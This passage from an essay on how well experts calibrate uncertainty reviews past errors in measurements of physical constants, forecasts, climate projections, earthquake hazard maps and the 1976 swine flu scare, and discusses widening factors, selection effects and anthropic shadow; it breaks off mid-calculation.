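Physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light and the mass of the electron many times over the past century, usually with a stated uncertainty. Later, much more precise measurements show how far off the earlier ones were. This record shows how well specialists judge uncertainty in the work they know best. It is also long enough for analysts to calculate a widening factor, a number based on past errors that they can multiply a stated range by.

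### Old values of physical constants against new ones

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Henrion and Fischhoff compared early measurements of fundamental constants with later values. They counted how often the new value lay more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If errors followed a normal curve and the stated uncertainties were right, this would happen 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999) that it happened in roughly 10% to 40% of cases.

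Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel report in *Factoring out bias and overconfidence* that 13 of 27 published ranges for the speed of light contained the value accepted today. The early teams did not always say what their ranges meant. If each range extended one standard deviation either side of the estimate, about 18 should have contained the true value, and a calibrated set would have 13 or fewer that did only about 2% of the time. The 2% figure assumes that the errors were independent, but they were not. Between 1935 and 1941, successive measurements converged on a speed 17 kilometres per second below the modern one.

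Some of the best-known errors came from one wrong input. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. In other cases nobody has found the cause. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

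Physicists measuring the neutron's lifetime did not become better calibrated with experience. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that successive measurements came closer to the true value, but that the teams narrowed their stated uncertainties about as fast as their errors shrank.

### Disagreements among 41,000 measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, avoided the need for a true value by comparing measurements with each other. The study covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing. For each pair of results for one quantity, *x*₁ ± *u*₁ and *x*₂ ± *u*₂, Bailey calculated

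*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

which is the size of the disagreement in units of the combined standard uncertainty. The last column of the table divides the *z* that contains 95% of disagreements by 1.96, the value for a normal curve. It gives the widening factor that a 95% range in each field would need.

| Field | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | *z* containing 95% | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
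| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Stable particles only | 9% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Normal curve | 5% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | 1.0 |

Disagreements with *z* above 5 ("five-sigma") were over 100,000 times as common in the laboratory comparisons as a normal curve implies, and about 35,000 times as common in medicine. Small disagreements were much closer to the expected frequency. In nuclear physics, 38% of pairs differed by more than one combined standard uncertainty, against an expected 32%. Researchers therefore judged the size of their ordinary errors fairly well but greatly underestimated the chance of large ones.

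A heavy-tailed distribution fit best in every field, with the chance of a disagreement larger than *z* eventually falling as *z*^−ν, where ν is between about 1.6 and 3.5. When ν is 2, doubling *z* cuts the chance by a factor of only four. The nuclear data are close to this pattern, with 3.3% of disagreements exceeding five units and 0.9% exceeding ten.

Careless or outdated work does not explain the heavy tails. Dropping all results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. Bailey suggests that researchers find most large errors by repeating a measurement under changed conditions, but that they can make only a few such checks,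 which usually share some equipment, theory or staff. Some large errors therefore go undetected. The problem may be worse than the table shows, because results that share a mistake agree with each other.

### How doubt about a standard deviation produces a heavy tail

Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, derived a widening rule from the assumption that scientists misjudge their own standard deviations. Suppose a scientist reports a value *A* with a standard deviation Δ, but the errors really have a standard deviation of *t*Δ, where *t* is unknown. If the true value is *a*, the miss in stated standard deviations is

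*x* = (*a* − *A*)/Δ

For any given *t*, *x* follows a normal curve with standard deviation *t*. Since experts are mostly overconfident, Shlyakhter assumes that *t* is never below 1 and that its values above 1 follow half of a normal curve:

*f*(*t*) = √(2/π) × (1/*u*) × exp(−(*t* − 1)²/2*u*²) for *t* > 1

The parameter *u* describes how badly scientists may misjudge their uncertainty. If *u* is 0, the stated standard deviation is right. If *u* is 1, the true standard deviation averages 1.8 times the stated one, and is more than three times as large in about one case in 20. If *u* is 3, it averages 3.4 times the stated one, and is more than seven times as large in one case in 20.

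The probability of a miss larger than *x* in either direction is the average over all values of *t*:

*S*(*x*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) erfc(*x*/(*t*√2)) d*t*, from *t* = 1 to infinity

Here erfc(*x*/(*t*√2)) is the chance that a normal error with standard deviation *t* is larger than *x*. A very large miss requires some combination of a badly understated standard deviation and bad luck. When *t* is large, the probability of each combination is roughly proportional to

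exp(−*x*²/2*t*² − *t*²/2*u*²)

The first term makes large values of *t* more likely to have caused the miss and the second makes them less likely, so the expression is greatest at an intermediate value, *t* = √(*ux*), where each term equals −*x*/(2*u*). The tail therefore falls roughly as exp(−*x*/*u*), compared with exp(−*x*²/2) for a normal distribution. If *x* doubles from four to eight, the exponent goes from −4 to −8 when *u* is 1, but from −8 to −32 under the normal curve. For quick estimates when *u* is at least 1 and *x* at least 3, Shlyakhter recommends *S*(*x*) ≈ exp(−*x*/(0.7*u* + 0.6)).

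### The fits and the excluded cases

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) estimated *u* for physical measurements by comparing 340 old results from nuclear and particle physics with recent ones at least four times as precise. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for example, was 3.3 stated standard deviations from the 1990 value. Old results missed the recent ones by more than two stated standard deviations in 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the type of measurement, and a curve with *u* of about 1 fitted the data. Repeated measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio gave a similar result.

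Forecasts were worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the figures for 1985, and American energy projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the figures for 1990. Both sets needed a *u* of about 3. The later energy projections were somewhat more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so misses that were large relative to the ranges remained about as common. The forecasters had given low and high values without a probability, and Shlyakhter assumed that they meant 68%. If they meant a higher probability, they were even more overconfident than the fit suggests.

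These fits leave out the largest misses. Shlyakhter dropped physical measurements that were off by more than ten standard deviations, to exclude blunders. The same cut-off removed 31 of 164 countries from the population data in one version of the analysis and 50 in the other. Of the 544 energy projections, he excluded the 144 that missed by more than 100 standard deviations, because he thought the model's inputs could not explain such large errors.

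With *u* at 3, only about 2.6% of misses should exceed ten standard deviations. A 95% range widened by this rule extends about eight standard deviations, so it would have missed every excluded case. Its coverage would have been at most 81% for the countries, using the smaller number of exclusions, and at most 74% for the energy projections. The rule therefore improves considerably on the original ranges, but its coverage falls short of the stated 95% even on the data used to derive it.

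Hammitt and Shlyakhter later measured the effect of such exclusions. In a set of 382 energy projections, 67 missed by more than ten standard deviations. The average squared miss was 668 times what a normal curve predicts and nearly 50 times what the widened curve with *u* = 3 predicts. Without those 67 cases, the average was about 1.4 times the widened curve's prediction.

Bailey points out that all the earlier studies reporting exponential tails had excluded some measurements, and that the largest had dropped the most discordant 20%. The choice of tail hardly matters for a 95% range, since the exponential rule with *u* = 1 extends it to 3.9 standard deviations and the nuclear data in Bailey's study require 4.0. For a 99.9% range, the exponential rule gives about eight standard deviations, but the nuclear data would require about 30 if their tail keeps falling at the same rate beyond ten.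 So an analyst can use either curve to correct an ordinary range, but not to correct the probability of an extreme event.

### Widening a 95% range

Suppose a forecaster expects a country to use 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in a future year, with a 95% range of 80 to 120. One standard deviation is 20/1.96, or 10.2 terawatt-hours. If *u* is 1, a 95% range must extend 3.85 standard deviations in each direction, so it becomes 61 to 139. If *u* is 3, it must extend 8.1 standard deviations, so it becomes 17 to 183.

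The widening factor depends on the stated probability as well as on *u*. The table lists the factors calculated from the formula for *S*(*x*).

| Stated probability | Factor if *u* = 1 | Factor if *u* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Siegrist and colleagues simplify the rule for physical measurements to doubling every 95% range. Doubling is adequate for 90% or 95% ranges, but it makes a 50% range too wide and a 99% range too narrow. A single factor would have had the same drawback for the combined COVID-19 forecasts.

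Ranges for small probabilities usually need widening on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an engineer puts a dam's yearly chance of failure at one in 10,000, with a 95% range extending a factor of ten either way. If *u* is 1, widening raises that factor to about 90 and the top of the range to about one in 110. If *u* is 3, the factor rises to about 14,000 and the top of the range exceeds 100%. Shlyakhter accepts that analysts must sometimes cut off the widened tail to avoid absurd results, but they rarely have outside evidence for exactly where to cut it.

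Longer tails also prevent one overconfident expert from overruling the rest. Hammitt and Shlyakhter combined 16 climate scientists' estimates of the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, using a method that gives zero probability to any value that even one expert rules out. One scientist ruled out anything above 1.0 °C, so the combined range ran from 0.7 to 1.0 °C, although most of the others expected far more warming. Adding tails with *u* = 3 to every estimate produced nearly the same result as leaving that scientist out.

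### A check of the sea-level example

Shlyakhter also applied the rule to a 1989 projection that sea level would rise by 33 ± 32 centimetres by 2050. He puts the probability of a rise above 150 centimetres at about five in a million under a normal curve and 1.8% with *u* at 1, or 3,400 times as high. These figures do not follow from the printed projection. A rise of 150 centimetres is 3.66 standard deviations above the projected 33, so the probability of exceeding it is about 130 in a million under a normal curve and 3.0% with *u* at 1, about 230 times as high. A standard deviation of roughly 27 centimetres instead of 32 would give probabilities close to the published ones.

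The correction weakens the headline figure but supports the case for heavier tails. Changing the standard deviation by a sixth changes the tail probability by a factor of more than 20 under the normal distribution, but by a factor of less than two under the widened one. Normal tail probabilities are therefore of little use when nobody knows the standard deviation to within a sixth.

The choice of *u* matters more. Shlyakhter had no record of past sea-level projections, so he used the value for physical measurements as a lower estimate. Sea level also depends on future population and energy use, for which he had fitted a value of 3. Using that value would raise the probability from 3% to about 13%. As with the glaciologists' estimates, stretching both sides equally adds too much width at the bottom. With *u* at 1, the rule raises the chance that sea level will fall by 2050 from 15% to 27%.

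### Three other corrections

Particle physicists take their widening factor from the measurements themselves. When the Particle Data Group, which compiles the field's reference values, averages *N* results, it calculates a scale factor

*S* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1))

where χ² is the sum of the squared differences from the average, each divided by the squared uncertainty of that result. If *S* is above 1, the group normally multiplies the uncertainty of the average by it. Suppose three teams measure a mass as 10, 12 and 15, each with an uncertainty of 1. The average is 12.3 ± 0.6, *S* is 2.5, and the reported uncertainty becomes 1.5.

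The method is older than the group. According to *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019), the physicist Raymond Birge began the regular adjustments of the fundamental constants in 1929, and metrologists call the same quantity the Birge ratio. *Fundamental Physical Constants* (Cohen and Taylor, 1987) reports a ratio of 1.89 from an initial fit for the 1986 adjustment, so the results were scattered almost twice as widely as their stated uncertainties implied.

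A scale factor requires no assumption about how overconfident other scientists have been, and it does not widen the range when results are consistent. But it does not correct for an error that all the measurements share. The six particle physics results from before 1973 agreed reasonably well, so their scale factor would have been close to 1, and the reported range would still have been far too narrow. Bailey found that physics results published close together agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that shared errors are common.

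In its 2013 report, the IPCC kept the range covering the central 90% of sea-level model results but labelled it only "likely", a term for probabilities above 66% (Curry 2018). If errors follow a normal curve, a range with exactly 66% coverage would have to be 1.7 times as wide to reach 90%. A model range of 40 to 80 centimetres would become about 25 to 95. This implied correction is close to the factor of 1.9 for physical measurements, but the IPCC left the widening to the reader. Planners who need an upper limit may use the top of the published range, and they cannot tell from the label how far above it the sea might rise.

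Analysts of public works use records of past projects to correct the best guess as well as the range. They divide the final cost of each comparable project by its original estimate, then multiply the new project's estimate by the resulting ratios. Suppose half of past tunnels cost more than 1.3 times their estimates, and one in ten cost more than 1.9 times. A new tunnel estimated at $100 million then needs a budget of $130 million to have an even chance of covering the final cost, and $190 million to have a 90% chance.

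Siegrist and colleagues recommend a general version of this method, in which the analyst adds the whole distribution of past errors to a new estimate. In one of their examples, doctors overestimated how long terminally ill patients would live by a factor of about 5.3 on average, so a rule that only widened the range would leave its centre much too high. The analyst must still avoid counting the same error twice. According to research that Siegrist and colleagues cite, ignoring rising prices accounts for 20% to 25% of the bias in cost estimates for large public projects. Someone who corrects the price assumptions and then applies the full historical uplift will overestimate the cost.

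### Objections to widening

Widening every range by the same factor penalises good studies. Doubling a calibrated 95% range raises its coverage to 99.99%, which makes the estimate look much less informative than it is. Shlyakhter acknowledges this and advises analysts to state the factor separately and apply it last, so that others can remove it.

However, good studies are hard to identify in advance. Bailey found much lighter tails when six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, but the same laboratories had heavy tails in analytical chemistry. When psychologists repeated 100 published experiments, the original researchers' experience and expertise did not significantly predict which results would hold up. A reputation for care is therefore a poor reason to exempt someone from widening, and a record of calibrated ranges on similar questions is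 a better one. Weather forecasters have such a record, and doubling their ranges would make their forecasts worse.

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which the factor comes, can change the result as much as the evidence does. In Bailey's data, the factor for a 95% range varies from 1.3 to 4.6. Corrections can differ even within one profession. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite a study in which doctors' probabilities of patient survival were reasonably well calibrated, but their predictions for terminally ill patients were far too optimistic. The direction of the correction can also differ, since cost estimates for public works are usually too low, while Siegrist and colleagues report that cost estimates for environmental regulations have consistently been too high. Analysts can limit their own discretion by choosing the reference class before seeing how it affects the result,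 and by giving results for more than one class.

Shlyakhter's rule does not remove bias, because his derivation assumes that best guesses are right on average. This was roughly true of the energy projections, whose errors were balanced between too high and too low. An earlier version, in Shlyakhter and Kammen's *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, let the average error vary as well as the standard deviation. This allows for a bias of unknown direction by lengthening the tails, but it does not move the best guess. If past errors have mostly gone one way, as the doctors' did, the analyst should shift the estimate first and then widen the range around it.

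Assessors who know that someone will double their ranges may also halve them beforehand, which would leave the final range no wider than before. Siegrist and colleagues describe a similar contest between people who exaggerate out of self-interest and decision makers who discount what they say. They compare it to traffic lights, where engineers delay the green light because some drivers run the red, and those drivers then learn that they can run it for longer. The analogy doesn't show that assessors have narrowed their ranges in practice. Siegrist and colleagues propose checking estimates against outcomes, which would expose deliberate narrowing as well as honest overconfidence. If experts applied the factor themselves, as Shlyakhter suggests, they would also have no reason to anticipate someone else's correction.

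How far to widen a range depends partly on its purpose. Grégis asks whether scientists should favour safety or precision when they evaluate uncertainty, and physicists have given different answers. Very wide ranges would make it hard to notice when two measurements conflict, which is often how physicists find an error. Curry stresses that overestimating sea-level rise is also a mistake, since it can lead people to pay for a higher wall than they need. When underestimating a hazard would do far more harm than overestimating it, a range that is somewhat too wide is better than one that is too narrow. Where no better record exists, the evidence supports at least doubling a 95% range from a physical measurement, and widening the range for a social or economic forecast about fourfold.

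## Selection effects and assessments that were accurate or too cautious

Widening factors based on past errors would be too large if people mainly recorded the errors. Suppose forecasters publish 200 perfectly calibrated 90% ranges. About 20 will miss the true value, and a reader who sees only those 20 will infer that coverage, the share of ranges containing the true value, is zero. If the reader also sees one in ten of the 180 successes, they will know of 38 cases and estimate coverage at 47%, close to what psychologists find in controlled tests of experts.

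Selection is a poor explanation for very large misses. If errors follow a normal curve, the largest of 200 is typically about 2.9 standard deviations, less than twice the distance from the best guess to the end of a 90% range. An error of five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million calibrated ranges, so picking out failures could not by itself turn up many of them.

People who judge an assessment after the event also tend to overestimate how predictable the event was (hindsight bias), and they rarely look for similar warnings that came to nothing. Mapmakers can make a related mistake when they revise a hazard map after an earthquake and then count that earthquake as a success for the new map. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* compares this to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then draws circles around the bullet holes.

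### Which evidence depends most on remembered failures

The table ranks some of the evidence by how far the outcome determined which cases researchers studied, starting with the most exposed.

| Evidence | Why researchers studied these cases | Exposure to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Tohoku | a disaster had happened | very high |
| Arctic sea ice up to 2006 | the ice was shrinking unexpectedly fast | high |
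| Review of WASH-1400 | critics doubted the study before the Three Mile Island accident | moderate |
| Laboratory tests | researchers chose the questions | depends on the questions |
| Delft expert panels | researchers pooled panels from many fields | low |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes | low |
| 41,000 scientific measurements | researchers compared all the results in large collections | low |

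Ranges were too narrow even in the evidence least exposed to selection effects. In the Forecast Hub, the median model's 95% ranges contained 78% of outcomes, and about three quarters of the Delft experts failed the accuracy test. The evidence for overprecision therefore does not come only from famous disasters. The widening factors for physical measurements also come from large collections. The rule for energy and population forecasts was fitted without the largest misses, so its widening factor was too small.

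Famous cases are a poor guide to whether assessors tend to overestimate or underestimate risk. Reviewers criticised WASH-1400 for its narrow uncertainty range, but the industry's analysts considered its mean too high. To measure how often assessors overestimate risk, researchers need records that include unremarkable forecasts as well as famous ones.

### Weather forecasts

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed American rain forecasts made between April 1967 and March 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the first of three forecast periods, the stated probability of rain differed from the observed frequency by an average of three percentage points. For the last period, the average difference was five points.

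Forecasters can also give good ranges. Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, asked forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee for 50% and 75% ranges for high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead. Each forecaster first chose a median, then repeatedly split the temperatures on each side of it into two equally likely parts.

| Stated probability | Coverage in Denver | Coverage in Milwaukee |
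|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 73.5% | 79.4% |

With 132 forecasts in Denver and 432 in Milwaukee, most of these differences from the stated probability could be due to chance. Coverage may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers rounded temperatures to whole degrees and counted a temperature at the end of a range as inside it. The experiment did not test 95% or 99% ranges, which had the largest shortfalls in the physical measurements.

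Five forecasters gave these ranges, and the other four gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width. The two in Denver who worked with fixed-width ranges consistently overestimated the chance that the temperature would fall inside them. Another experiment, by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, asked for probabilities of average temperatures up to five days ahead and of total rainfall over five days. From the published results, Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that the participants' 98% ranges would have missed about 30% of the outcomes. Weather forecasters who are well calibrated on their usual task can therefore be badly calibrated on a fairly similar one.

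### Projections of global temperature

Climate models underestimated the early loss of Arctic sea ice, but they projected average global surface temperature much more accurately. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that projected both carbon dioxide and the resulting temperature. They found 14 projections and added three from IPCC reports, for a total of 17 published between 1970 and 2001. This method is much less prone to selection effects than collecting projections that became famous.

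They then compared each projection with temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little, so the projections showed no strong tendency to exaggerate warming.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues calculated the warming per unit of forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by human activity. They multiplied this by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

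implied warming = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing, and *F*₂ₓ is 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The 17 projections are not independent, because three came from running one 1988 model with different emissions paths, at most one of which could have come true. Several models from the 1970s got the temperature right because their errors offset each other, as did those in the IPCC's 1990s sea-level projection. These 1970s models exaggerated warming by ignoring the time the oceans take to warm, but understated it by leaving out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The comparison is good evidence that modellers' best guesses were useful, but it does not show how often their ranges contained the outcome, because it tests each projection against confidence intervals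 that the reviewers calculated.

### Earthquake shaking over several centuries

The earthquakes that made hazard maps look dangerously optimistic are also a selected sample. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compared maps with historical records of shaking. The California map, for example, shows the level of shaking expected to be exceeded once in 475 years on average. The records cover 162 years, so shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at least once at 29% of sites (1 − exp(−162/475)), but it did so at only 6%.

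| Region | Years of records | Average interval on map (years) | Sites expected to exceed it | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 66% | 34% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66% | 27% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33% | 3% |

This table suggests that Japan's maps predicted too much shaking, although Tohoku alone would suggest the opposite. Both conclusions are doubtful. The comparison in the table depends on an equation that converts the maps' forecasts of ground acceleration or velocity into the effects on people and buildings described in historical records. The standard equations work well for average shaking but overestimate the effects of the unusually strong shaking that dominates hazard maps. Correcting this closed 40% to 70% of the gap between forecast and recorded shaking in California.

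Some of the remaining gap comes from deliberate caution. Mapmakers usually publish the mean of several alternative models, and a few high results pull that mean above the median. Using the median instead reduced the gap by about 10% in California and 14% in France. Missing records of smaller earthquakes explain another 10% to 15% of the gap in California.

Luck may explain some of the rest. According to Temblor's *Earthquake hazard maps may overestimate shaking dangers*, the California dataset has 46,502 observations from only 62 earthquakes. One great earthquake could push many sites over the mapped level at once, so the number of sites makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

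Instrumental records avoid the conversion problem but are shorter. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used about 50 years of measurements from 143 stations. All three models predicted too many cases of the most frequent level of shaking tested, but their predictions for rarer levels were compatible with the record. The agreement at rarer levels is weak support for the models, because so few cases are expected in 50 years that a wrong model could also pass. Salditch and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic flaw in hazard modelling.

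### The 1976 swine flu forecast

In January 1976, a swine influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. *The New Flu*, a chapter in Neustadt and Fineberg's (1978) history of the episode, reports one death, 13 known illnesses and up to 500 infections. Experts believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. On 15 March, the US health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

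*Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (Kilbourne, 2006) recounts that no cases appeared outside Fort Dix in the following months. By then the government had begun a programme that vaccinated 43 million people. It abandoned the programme after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

The government's scientific advisers had been much less certain than Mathews. In *Cooper Endorses*, another chapter of the history, members of the vaccine advisory committee recall thinking the virus had a 2% or 20% chance of spreading. If they thought the same figures applied separately to the virus being as severe as in 1918, the chance of another 1918 was between one in 2,500 and one in 25. The director of the Center for Disease Control then wrote of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic. When Mathews asked about the probability, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took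 this to mean more than zero and thought no government could defend having done nothing if the pandemic came.

The committee members gave these figures to historians after the programme had failed, so hindsight may have lowered them. Estimates recorded at the time are better evidence. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that 15 scientists surveyed in April and May 1976 put the probability of further outbreaks at 10%. They expected any epidemic to resemble the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 more than that of 1918. No further cases appeared, as someone who gave a 10% chance should have expected.

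The risk estimate therefore rose as it passed from the experts to the politicians, whereas NASA management's figure was far below the engineers'. In both cases, the official figure hid the uncertainty among the people who knew most.

A short record also misled some experts. In February 1976 Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, wrote in The New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Virologists later decided that the 1946 strain had not changed enough to count as a pandemic virus. Dowdle counts four pandemics from 1890 to 1968, at intervals of 28, 39 and 11 years.

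People remember the swine flu forecast because the government spent heavily acting on it. Overestimates that lead to no such spending are easy to forget, so lists of famous errors probably contain too few of them.

### Feedback on similar cases

Weather forecasters make similar forecasts every day and soon learn the result. A forecaster who gives one 90% range a day should miss about 37 times a year. If the ranges contain only 70% of outcomes, the forecaster will miss about 110 times. Reactor analysts could work for a whole career without seeing a core damage accident at a plant they had assessed.

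Learning the outcomes may not be enough to correct overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learned the results throughout. The expert's 50% ranges contained the actual attendance only 37% of the time, and any improvement came in the first few days. In another experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa gave students a detailed report on their errors and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. The share of true answers outside the students' 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still far above the 2% expected from well-calibrated ranges.

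American weather forecasters also had years of practice in stating probabilities, since their service had been issuing public rain probabilities since 1965. They also had yesterday's weather as a good guide to how wrong today's forecast might be. The simple COVID-19 baseline benefited from the same kind of information because it took its ranges from recent changes in deaths.

Climate modellers have made good best guesses of global temperature without frequent feedback, even though they had to wait decades to check their projections. They could test their models against past temperatures, and global temperature follows a fairly steady trend once researchers average out the weather. But without frequent feedback, there is little direct evidence that their uncertainty ranges are wide enough.

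### Do test questions exaggerate overconfidence?

Researchers can also select for failures by writing test questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, people who associate potatoes with Ireland may choose Ireland, though relying on such associations usually helps. Lichtenstein and colleagues call such questions "deceptive" and warn that a short test may contain too many of them.

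From the early 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists argued that the way researchers chose questions explains much of the overconfidence in two-choice tests. Suppose a rule of thumb gives the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. Someone who uses it and is 80% confident each time is calibrated. But if a researcher keeps all 20 questions where the rule fails and only 30 of the others, the same person will get 60% right and appear overconfident by 20 percentage points. Gigerenzer's group found that overconfidence largely disappeared when they drew questions at random from a defined set, such as pairs of German cities. Other psychologists replied that some overconfidence remained in their own random samples.

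Whether researchers find overconfidence or underconfidence can also depend on the proportion of easy questions. In a 1962 study, Stuart Oskamp asked students and clinical psychologists to judge from personality tests whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. They were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy cases, where they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

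This objection is less convincing for ranges. In the test of students and IT professionals, experts' 90% ranges contained the answer about 44% of the time. If those experts were calibrated, the researchers must have been about 11 times as likely to choose a question whose answer fell outside the expert's range as one whose answer fell inside. Selection that strong is unlikely to happen by accident.

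An experiment by David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards gives more direct evidence, because different groups answered questions about the same 20 quantities. One group stated the limits of its 98% ranges, and 34% of the true answers fell outside them. Another group gave probabilities that each quantity exceeded values the researchers had chosen, such as a Canadian population of 25 million. Only 5% of the true answers fell outside the 98% ranges implied by those probabilities. The choice of quantities cannot explain this difference, but the researchers' values may have given the second group a hint about how widely to spread its answers.

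People may also base a range on the few examples they can remember. If someone recalls four comparable cases and uses the lowest and highest as the limits, the next case has only a 60% chance of falling between them, even if all five are random draws from the same distribution. It would take 19 remembered cases to raise that chance to 90%. A person can give ranges that are too narrow without misjudging any example or facing a trick question.

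### Quiet years

Records of rare events can also make assessments look better than they are. Suppose the official estimate of a plant's yearly accident risk is one in 10,000, but the true risk is one in 1,000. The plant still has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident, compared with 99.7% if the official estimate is right. Thirty years without an accident is therefore almost no evidence for the official estimate over the higher one.

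If assessors estimate the accident risk at 100 independent plants and every estimate is ten times too low, about three plants will have had accidents after 30 years. The estimates for the other 97 will look sound, though they are just as wrong. A reader who heard only about the three accidents would be right to distrust the estimates, but could not know this from those accidents alone.

Comparing the number of accidents with the number expected solves the selection problem. If the official estimates were right, we would expect 0.3 accidents in 3,000 plant-years, and the chance of three or more would be only 0.4%. This comparison requires counting both the accidents and the years without accidents, so complete records are more useful than a list of either alone.

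### Catastrophes that leave no record

Some failures are missing from the historical record because they left too little evidence. Researchers who study how long historical states last have concluded that states become less resilient during their first 200 years. Wand (2024) suggests instead that states that collapsed early left too few traces to enter the databases, so the young states that remain look unusually durable.

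An extreme version of this concern applies to catastrophes that would have killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic shadow* that people may underestimate such risks because they can only look back on histories that allowed them to exist. If 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills all potential observers 90% of the time, about 500 would have no catastrophe and about 50 would have one that left survivors. Observers would then live on about 550 planets, and only about 9% of those would have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%.

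Turchin (2022) uses this reasoning in *A Pin and a Balloon* to suggest that natural global catastrophes may be more frequent than the record implies. He adds that one may be long overdue, so an unexpectedly small human action could set it off.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, gives an analogy in which catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. Observers who still see a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they know their planet's history, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

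The disagreement depends on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose an observer on one of the 1,000 planets finds no past catastrophe and wants to know whether the risk was 10% or 50%. A history without a catastrophe has a 90% chance under the lower risk and a 50% chance under the higher one, so it favours the lower risk by a factor of 1.8. Someone who takes survival for granted must compare only the planets with observers. On those planets, the chances of a history without a catastrophe are 99% and 91%, and the factor falls to about 1.1. But survival was also more likely under the lower risk (91% against 55%), and counting it as evidence restores the factor of 1.8 and removes the shadow.

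Critics have the stronger case if observers may treat their own existence as a fact that could have been otherwise. Defenders can reply that nobody could have observed the alternative. The dispute does not affect the record of reactor accidents, shuttle losses, earthquakes or epidemics, because all of these left people alive to record them. For a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, its absence so far is weak evidence of safety even if the critics are right, because a history without one is less than twice as likely under a 10% risk as under a 50% risk.

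## The chance that the risk analysis itself is wrong

When a catastrophe has never happened, assessors have to estimate its probability by argument, and some of their estimates are extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that such an estimate holds only if the argument is sound. Someone who calculates a risk of one in a billion may have made a serious mistake, and the chance of that is usually much greater than one in a billion.

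### The formula and an example

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the analysis is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The reported figure is only P(X|A), the risk if the analysis is sound. Suppose this figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The total is

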